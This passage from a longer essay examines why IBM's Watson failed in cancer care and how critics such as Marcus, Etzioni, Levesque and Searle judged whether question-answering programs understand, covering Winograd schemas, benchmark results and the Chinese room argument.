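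In January 2022 IBM announced that it was selling much of what remained of its Watson health business. Ross said the value lay in the data, which went to a private equity company.

### Ferrucci's father

Ferrucci, who built Watson, agrees with Marcus on much of this. He told Marcus that people sometimes make decisions based on statistical experience of similar cases and sometimes by reasoning from the facts of the case in front of them.

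Ferrucci explained the difference with a story about his father, who had a cardiac arrest at a party in a restaurant. At the hospital, a resident told him that his father was brain dead and that Ferrucci would have to sign a do-not-resuscitate order. When Ferrucci asked how the resident knew, the resident said that 98 percent of people who came in under similar circumstances turned out to be brain dead. Ferrucci wanted "a deductive, logical argument" about his father in particular. Within 24 hours, it was clear that his father had no brain damage.

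The statistic could still be correct, because two patients in every hundred would be in the position of Ferrucci's father. The resident mistakenly treated a high probability as an established fact. More evidence about the patient would have helped, but that evidence would probably have been statistical too. A brain scan, for example, is useful because doctors know how earlier patients with similar scans fared. The two ways of deciding are therefore less separate than Ferrucci suggests, though he was right to ask for evidence about his father.

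Some doctors who used Watson for Oncology wanted the same thing. Taewoo Kang, a breast cancer surgeon in South Korea, told STAT that it sometimes recommended a taxane, a type of chemotherapy drug, for patients whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes. Kang normally used taxanes only when it had spread there. The supporting study that the product displayed was about patients whose cancer had spread, and the product did not explain why it had chosen the drug for a particular patient.

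Ferrucci, Watson's lead scientist, had seen the risk early. According to a *New York Times* article quoted in Slashdot's *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson?*, he had to convince IBM that Watson was not a magic answer box, and explained that his team had engineered it to find word patterns for a trivia game. Marcus made a stronger claim in the podcast, that Watson "wasn't able to reason". This went further than his own 2012 description, and the program could at least use a birth date to rule out a candidate answer. Ferrucci's plans for a medical machine implied only that it would have to work differently from the quiz program.

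### Bad data or a lack of reasoning?

Isaac Kohane, who chairs the biomedical informatics department at Harvard Medical School, gave Marcus a different explanation of the failure. He said that accessing and cleaning data make up 80 percent of the work in machine learning, and that IBM had done this badly. It had also barely connected the system to patients' actual data. If Kohane is right, a program that reasoned no better than Watson might have done well with better data. Marcus agreed that the data was a problem but said it was not the biggest one.

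Much of the evidence favors Kohane. Chin did not have enough patients, and IBM blamed the invented cases in its own slides. At the University of North Carolina, IBM's technologists struggled with messy and incomplete genetic data, while the cancer doctors had assumed Watson "was an answer machine" (Advisory Board, 2021). Norman Sharpless, who headed the cancer center there, said the two sides talked past each other for about a year.

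The work of Suchi Saria, a guest on Marcus's podcast, is another reason to side with Kohane. She built a system that monitors patients' records and warns staff of possible sepsis, a dangerous overreaction to infection. Nothing in Marcus's account suggests that it gives doctors the kind of argument Ferrucci wanted. Yet in a two-year study at five hospitals, it identified 82 percent of cases and cut the time to antibiotics by almost two hours. Her team estimated that it reduced deaths by about 18 percent, though the study was not a randomized trial, so something else may explain part of the improvement. Saria had spent years on this single condition, and she began by working out which patients really had it, because the billing codes were unreliable.

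Someone at IBM had proposed starting small as well. Martin Kohn, a former chief medical scientist at IBM Research, recommended demonstrating Watson on narrow tasks, such as predicting whether a patient would react badly to a particular drug. "I was told I didn't understand," he said in Lohr (2021), in *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson?*

Still, Kohane's explanation and Marcus's overlap when the data consists of prose. The HER2 results that Caroline wanted were in the records, and any oncologist could have read them, but they were effectively missing for a program that couldn't read notes well.

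One of Kohane's examples also involves both problems. Among white men aged 50 to 65 with a low white blood cell count, the chance of dying within three years was 53 percent if staff drew the blood at three in the morning, and less than 3 percent if they did so at three in the afternoon. A blood test in the middle of the night usually means that the patient is in the hospital and very ill. A program could use the time of the test to predict deaths without any information about why the time matters, but it might then wrongly recommend moving tests to the afternoon to save lives.

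Poor data and an overambitious first task probably explain more of the failure than the program's inability to reason. But Marcus has a good explanation of why IBM chose that task, which is that it took a victory at Jeopardy! as evidence that the program was ready for medicine.

### Was Marcus moving the goalposts?

In 2014, the philosopher Samir Chopra criticized Marcus's skepticism as "following a well-worn path". In Chopra's account, enthusiasts predict human-level machines, and skeptics name something that machines can't do. When a machine does it, as with chess or Jeopardy!, the skeptics reply that it was never much of a test. Chopra also objected to treating "understanding" as something mysterious behind a performance. He argued that people show they understand a book by writing about it or drawing conclusions from it, and he saw no reason to judge machines differently.

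The complaint about moving goalposts is weak against Marcus's argument from medicine, because IBM itself chose cancer as the next goal. His point about understanding is harder to defend. In 2023 he said that no machine could "even now" work all the way through the cytoplasm clue. By then ChatGPT could answer such a clue and explain mitosis, so he must have wanted something more, but he didn't say what.

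Marcus and Davis had been clearer in 2019, when they listed questions about Mr. Thompson that a good reader should be able to answer. They asked a leading program of the time some questions of their own, and it wrongly answered that Mr. Thompson had found the pocketbook. They wrote that deep learning was "not going to solve this problem". Today's language models are deep learning systems, and they answer questions like these easily.

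### Reading patients' notes

Marcus had long doubted that AI was ready for diagnosis. MIT IDE's *Gary Marcus Probes AI's Limitations* (2017) reports that he told a seminar that year that 80 percent accuracy might be good enough for advertising but not for medicine. In *Rebooting AI*, he and Davis imagined a computerized assistant listening to a doctor ask about chest pain during exertion. The patient says of cutting the yard, "I felt like an elephant was sitting on me." Marcus and Davis expected a machine to register only "some rambling about large mammals and yard work". In the podcast, he said that AI could not yet read patients' notes, interpret them correctly and relate them to the medical literature well enough to produce a treatment plan.

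The part about reading quickly became outdated. A current language model can handle the elephant example and find a HER2 result in a paragraph. Proposing a treatment is harder, partly for reasons unrelated to language. The notes may leave out a test done at another hospital, or the patient's insurance may not cover the drug. South Korean researchers found that insurance did not cover the treatment Watson for Oncology recommended most often for breast cancer.

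Agreement with doctors would not be enough either to show that such a plan was any good. To show that, researchers would have to compare how patients fare with and without the advice. IBM had run no such clinical trial by the time of STAT's 2017 investigation, three years after it put Watson for Oncology on sale.

### Watson and the promises of language models

Kohane told Marcus that when he described his research, students and other professors would ask why it was needed, since Watson was already solving the problem. Marcus worried in 2023 that large companies' promises were again crowding out academic labs. That July, the computer scientist Ehud Reiter explicitly compared language models with Watson in *LLM hype brings memories of IBM Watson* (Reiter, 2023). He thought the new technology was much more powerful, but he saw the same talk of revolution and the same impressive demos with few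 successful products behind them. His criticism about products is much weaker now, because people use chatbots on a scale that Watson never approached.

In November 2026, Marcus likened a prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, to the promises of Elizabeth Holmes, whose company Theranos made false claims about its blood tests. Amodei had reportedly predicted cures for cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness in less than ten years. In *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back*, Marcus (2026) argued that cancer is more than one disease and will take more than a decade to eradicate. He may well be right, but his reason is about cancer and would apply however well the AI could reason.

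## Oren Etzioni, Hector Levesque and John Searle: answering questions and understanding them

Marcus and IBM disagreed about whether skill at a quiz would carry over to medicine, but three other critics were more interested in what people could conclude from right answers. Oren Etzioni accepted the quiz result but wanted separate evidence for every later claim. Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, warned that a program can get answers right by using tricks. The philosopher John Searle held that no program understands anything merely by running, however well it answers.

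### Etzioni's praise and scorn

In 2011 Etzioni directed the Turing Center at the University of Washington, where he worked on programs that collect facts by reading text. During the week of the match, he called it "a historic moment" and ranked it with Deep Blue's chess match against Garry Kasparov, as Jones reported in *Jeopardy-Playing Watson Computer System Could Revolutionize Research*. He also thought IBM had basically achieved in a few years what Cyc had set out to do decades earlier. Cyc is a project, begun in 1984, whose staff type human knowledge into a database by hand.

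That was too generous, because Cyc's founders wanted a program that could reason with everyday knowledge, whereas IBM had built one that found short factual answers. Patrick Winston, an AI researcher at MIT, told Jones that Watson did not attempt common sense at all, and that he planned to go to bed early and watch the reruns. Etzioni, who was more careful about products, said that systems like Watson were not yet ready for "prime time".

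By 2017 Etzioni was running the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit research institute in Seattle, and his remarks about Watson had become much harsher. In a Wired article by Tom Simonite, he called the original system "a terrific achievement", then joked that the only intelligent thing about Watson was its PR department. The blogger JL (2017) reposted the article under the title *IBM's Watson Won Jeopardy, But Can It Win the Business of Artificial Intelligence?* Arnold (2017), in *IBM Watson*, credited the joke to an unnamed "wizard" at the institute.

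He made the same distinction that October in a lecture, *Is Artificial Intelligence Good or Evil?* (Etzioni, 2017). He listed the Jeopardy! victory among AI's real successes, but said he meant the program and not the brand. A few weeks later, in Xconomy's *Etzioni on A.I. Hype, Reality, Lifesaving Potential, and More* (2017), he said that AI had become a marketing bandwagon and that there was "no bigger miscreant" than IBM Watson. He complained that IBM had made "very outlandish claims" about health care and had not backed them up with data, and said he had called the company "the Donald Trump of A.I."

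### "Show me"

Etzioni told Xconomy that he judged such claims by two rules. The first was to ignore whether a product had AI in its name and ask to see what it could do. DeepMind, he pointed out, became famous because its program AlphaGo beat a world champion at Go. The second was to be more skeptical the more complex and many-sided the promised task was. He found a claim more believable when the company had a lot of data and wanted to train a model for one narrow decision, such as where to place a piece on a board.

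The quiz program fares well under both rules because IBM demonstrated it in public, on a single task, after training it on old clues with known answers. Watson for Oncology fares badly under both, since choosing a cancer treatment involves many kinds of evidence and IBM had no trial showing that patients did better. Etzioni could therefore consistently praise the quiz program and scorn the Watson brand.

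The Wired article gives a smaller example of the same problem. Ashok Goel, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, used Watson to build a bot that answered students' questions in an online course. Its answers were usually right, but it could answer relatively few questions because people had to label so much of the data by hand. Goel gradually stopped using Watson for this. Ruchir Puri, Watson's chief architect, replied that this impression of the product was partly "antiquated". IBM had begun to offer "starter packs" of knowledge about industries such as banking, and planned to use transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned from one problem to another. This was a sensible response to Goel's difficulty, but mostly a promise about future versions.

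Etzioni was not a neutral judge, because his institute was extending Semantic Scholar, its search engine for scientific papers, into biomedicine. The Xconomy interview previewed his upcoming talk on the project. In his October lecture he had asked whether a cure for some cancer might already be hidden in thousands of papers, which resembled IBM's own advertising. Whatever his motives, IBM could have answered his complaint about data by publishing some.

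IBM's best-known reply to its critics in 2017 appeared that June in *Has IBM Watson's AI Technology Fallen Victim to Hype?* (Darrow, 2017), before Etzioni's harshest remarks. A spokeswoman said IBM had trained Watson on six types of cancer and planned to add eight more that year. She also listed the kinds of companies that used it, and said no "serious person" could easily deny that Watson was working on significant problems "and making progress". These facts show how much IBM was doing, but not whether any patient or customer was better off.

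Etzioni revised his opinion after seeing test results. For Lohr's 2021 article in the *New York Times*, the Allen Institute compared language tools from IBM, Amazon, Google and Microsoft on standard tasks, such as identifying the people and places in a text. According to Advisory Board, Watson did as well as its competitors and sometimes better. Etzioni said he was "quite surprised" and that IBM had "gotten its act together, certainly in these capacities". That qualification matters because finding names in a text is a narrow skill, and being good at it is little evidence that a product can advise a cancer doctor.

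### Could a crocodile run a steeplechase?

Etzioni's rules work well for a buyer, who mostly needs to know whether a product does its job. Levesque wanted to know whether a program that answers a question has understood it. In a 2013 lecture, *On Our Best Behaviour*, he argued that a program's performance could easily mislead people about whether it understands.

One of Levesque's examples is whether a crocodile could run a steeplechase. Marcus, who retold the argument in the *New Yorker*, changed it to an alligator and the hundred-meter hurdles. Most people have never considered the question, but they can work out that a crocodile's legs are too short to get it over the jumps. A program could reach the same answer without using any facts about legs. It could search a large collection of text for crocodiles in steeplechases and answer no when it found none. Levesque called this a cheap trick.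 The program would also answer no for a gazelle if nobody had written about one in a steeplechase, and it would be wrong, because a gazelle could clear the jumps.

For example, the quiz program could answer the cytoplasm clue correctly even though it mistakenly rated fluids as liquids.

Boris Katz, a researcher at MIT, drew his conclusion from Watson's wrong answers, even though the program used some of his own research. His question-answering system START breaks a sentence into short three-part statements. Given a line from *Tom Sawyer* in which Tom examines two large needles stuck in the lapels of his jacket, it records that Tom examined the needles, that Tom has a jacket, that the jacket has lapels, and so on. A program can match these statements to a question more easily than it can match a full diagram of the sentence's grammar.

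Katz told Hardesty (2011), in *The Brains Behind Watson*, that researchers had already invented nearly everything in Watson during a government program that began in 2003, but that IBM had carried it out "an order of magnitude better than everyone else did". He still thought that blunders such as answering "Toronto" showed Watson was not capable of anything like human cognition. These blunders are only suggestive evidence, because people also give silly answers and Watson probably made the Toronto mistake by misjudging what the clue required. Levesque looked for a more systematic test, a set of questions that could not be answered with simple tricks.

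### A Winograd schema

Levesque had proposed such questions in 2011 and developed them with Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern. They named them Winograd schemas after Terry Winograd, the computer scientist who had published the original example. Here is one:

*The large ball crashed right through the table because it was made of steel. What was made of steel?*

The answer is the ball. If "styrofoam" replaces "steel", the answer becomes the table. The two sentences have the same grammar, so a program cannot use grammar to choose between the nouns. If it always picks the first noun, or always the nearer one, it will get one sentence wrong. To get both right for good reasons, it has to use the facts that steel is strong, styrofoam is weak, and a strong object can break through a weak one.

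The designers also tried to avoid sentences that a program could solve by word association. In one sentence they rejected, a racecar zoomed past a school bus because "it" was going so fast. Racecars and speed appear together so often in text that a program could choose the racecar without considering which vehicle passed the other.

In his lecture, Levesque made the table sentence harder to solve from memory. He replaced "styrofoam" with an invented name, XYZZY, and gave some facts about the material, including that it is a trademarked product, is usually white and is 98 percent air. Only the last of these helps. Someone who has just read it can tell that the table was made of XYZZY, although no earlier text connects that name with tables. Watson could find evidence in text, but this question requires a program to pick out the relevant fact and apply it to a situation the text does not describe.

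### How programs passed the tests

At first the schemas were as hard for programs as Levesque had hoped. In a 2016 contest built around them, the best entry got 58 percent right in the opening round, not far above guessing. Three years later, several systems scored above 90 percent. These were language models that researchers had trained further on similar sentences. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues describe this progress in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2023), whose authors include Marcus and both of Levesque's original collaborators.

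That extra training may have been a new kind of trick. In *Back to Square One* (2021), Elazar and colleagues tested popular language models without the extra training and gave credit only when a model got both sentences of a pair right. The models did no better than chance. So the 2019 scores showed that a model could learn to solve schemas, but they were poor evidence that it had the everyday knowledge people use to solve them.

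Today's chatbots are much stronger. They can usually solve a schema with no practice examples and explain the answer, and they can handle new materials like XYZZY. By Levesque's standard, this is better evidence of understanding, particularly when the sentence is new, since the original schemas have been on the web for years. But in early 2026 many models made mistakes about walking to a car wash because they relied on a familiar association, the kind of error Levesque had warned about. In his 2017 lecture, Etzioni had also used car washing to illustrate AI's lack of common sense, showing a picture of a man washing his car in the rain.

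Etzioni preferred to test AI with school exams. He told Xconomy that he would consider good scores on standardized tests an early sign of progress toward general AI, and his institute was building a program called Aristo to take them. In 2016 the best system in an open contest run by the institute got 59.3 percent on eighth-grade science questions. By 2019 Aristo got more than 90 percent on the eighth-grade New York Regents science exam and more than 83 percent on the twelfth-grade one, as Clark, Etzioni and colleagues reported in *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams*. These scores exclude questions that used diagrams or required a written answer. Like DeepQA, Aristo combined several methods of answering questions, but most of its late improvement came from language models.

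This success did not persuade Etzioni that language models understood what they read. In Stanford HAI's *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?* (2020), he denied that GPT-3, a language model OpenAI had released that year, could understand even one sentence as richly as a ten-year-old does. He thought the excitement about GPT-3 resembled the reaction to the Logic Theorist, a 1950s program that proved theorems from a well-known logic book and led some people to think human-level intelligence was close.

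He then described how he would run a Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person through written conversation. He would start by giving the program the full SAT, the American college entrance exam, including the essay. In March 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored 710 out of 800 on the SAT's reading and writing section and 700 on math. The exam no longer had an essay by then, but writing coherent essays is one of the things language models do best. The SAT scores meet only the opening part of his test, because Etzioni had also said that he knew how to probe a program's weak spots. The car wash question did this successfully three years after OpenAI's report.

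Mathematics provides stronger evidence of reasoning than any multiple-choice exam. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The comparison with the Logic Theorist no longer works here, because that program proved theorems people had already proved. Levesque's worry about tricks also has much less force. A program can guess "no" about the crocodile and be right, but it cannot guess its way through a long proof in which any false step would fail the check. Alpöge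 guided the approach, as Mowshowitz recounts in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), so the achievement is not Claude's alone. A proof also tests reasoning from exact definitions, which is a different skill from noticing that a car has to be at the car wash.

### Searle's Chinese room

None of these results would have changed the mind of Searle (1932–2025), who taught at Berkeley. Soon after the match, he wrote a *Wall Street Journal* article headlined "Watson Doesn't Know It Won on 'Jeopardy!'" The blog post *Just FYI* quotes the article's main argument, which Searle had first published in 1980.

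Searle imagines himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and an English book of instructions for handling them. People outside pass in symbols that he doesn't know are questions. He follows the instructions and passes other symbols back. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he understands no Chinese. A computer running a program also only handles symbols according to rules, so Searle concluded that it understands nothing either. He wrote that Watson had no way to get from symbols to meanings.

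Searle had first aimed this argument at Roger Schank. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, he was responding to the claim that programs such as Schank's literally understood the stories they answered questions about. The argument applied to SAM, which worked out why John didn't pay for his burnt hamburger, as much as it would to Watson thirty years later. Adding the goals, plans and memories that Schank found missing in Watson would not have satisfied Searle, because a programmer would have to supply them as more symbols and rules.

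The most common objection, which Searle associated with Schank's university, Yale, is that the man in the room is only one part of a system that also includes the instructions and the stored symbols. The system as a whole may understand Chinese even though he does not. Searle answered that if he memorized everything and left the room, he would be the whole system and still wouldn't know the Chinese word for hamburger.

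The philosopher David Cole disputed this answer. Suppose people ask Searle in Chinese what he had for breakfast or what he thinks of Mao. The replies will come from the program and won't express Searle's memories or opinions. So if anyone understands the questions, it isn't Searle, and his ignorance of Chinese can't settle whether someone or something else understands them. This is a good reason to doubt Searle's proof, but it doesn't show that any program understands.

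Levesque challenged Searle's argument differently in *Is It Enough to Get the Behavior Right?* (2009). He replaced the Chinese conversation with a simpler task, in which a man who cannot add uses a book to find the sum of any list of twenty ten-digit numbers. A book that listed every possible question with its answer would need 10 to the power of 200 entries, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Any book that fits in the room must therefore contain a method of adding, and a man who memorizes and follows that method has learned to add. Levesque concluded that some behavior is too complex to produce without the corresponding ability. Searle could reply that adding is only the handling of symbols by rules, whereas understanding a word requires knowing what it refers to. Levesque's argument works best for skills like arithmetic and proof, and less well for understanding words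 like "hamburger".

When Etzioni said in his 2017 lecture that AlphaGo "doesn't even know it won", he was describing a limit on what it could do, though the remark sounds like Searle's. He had just explained that AlphaGo could not play poker, cross a street or tell anyone about the game of Go. A current chatbot can play a game, report that it won and discuss the deciding move, which answers a good part of Etzioni's complaint. Even Watson kept track of all three players' scores and used them to place its bets. Searle would regard these scores and reports as only more symbols.

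Searle accepted that machines can think, since he regarded the brain as a machine that does. He objected to the idea that running a program is enough for thinking. His objection therefore applies equally to Watson, GPT-3 and Claude. It can't explain why Watson answered "Toronto", because it would apply just as well to a program that answered "Chicago". Levesque and Etzioni, by contrast, both named things a better program could do to change their minds.

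Searle also accepted AI as a useful tool. David Ferrucci told Discover, in *A supercomputer wins jeopardy*, that his goal was "to simply solve a task". The Chinese room argument doesn't count against that goal, but it does count against IBM's statement that cognitive systems "understand", if IBM meant this literally. John Kelly of IBM had said that Watson understood but was not sentient. Searle, who in his later work tied understanding closely to consciousness, would have rejected that combination. Philosophers who separate the two can accept it as a possibility, but they would still need evidence that Watson understood anything, such as success on Levesque's schemas.
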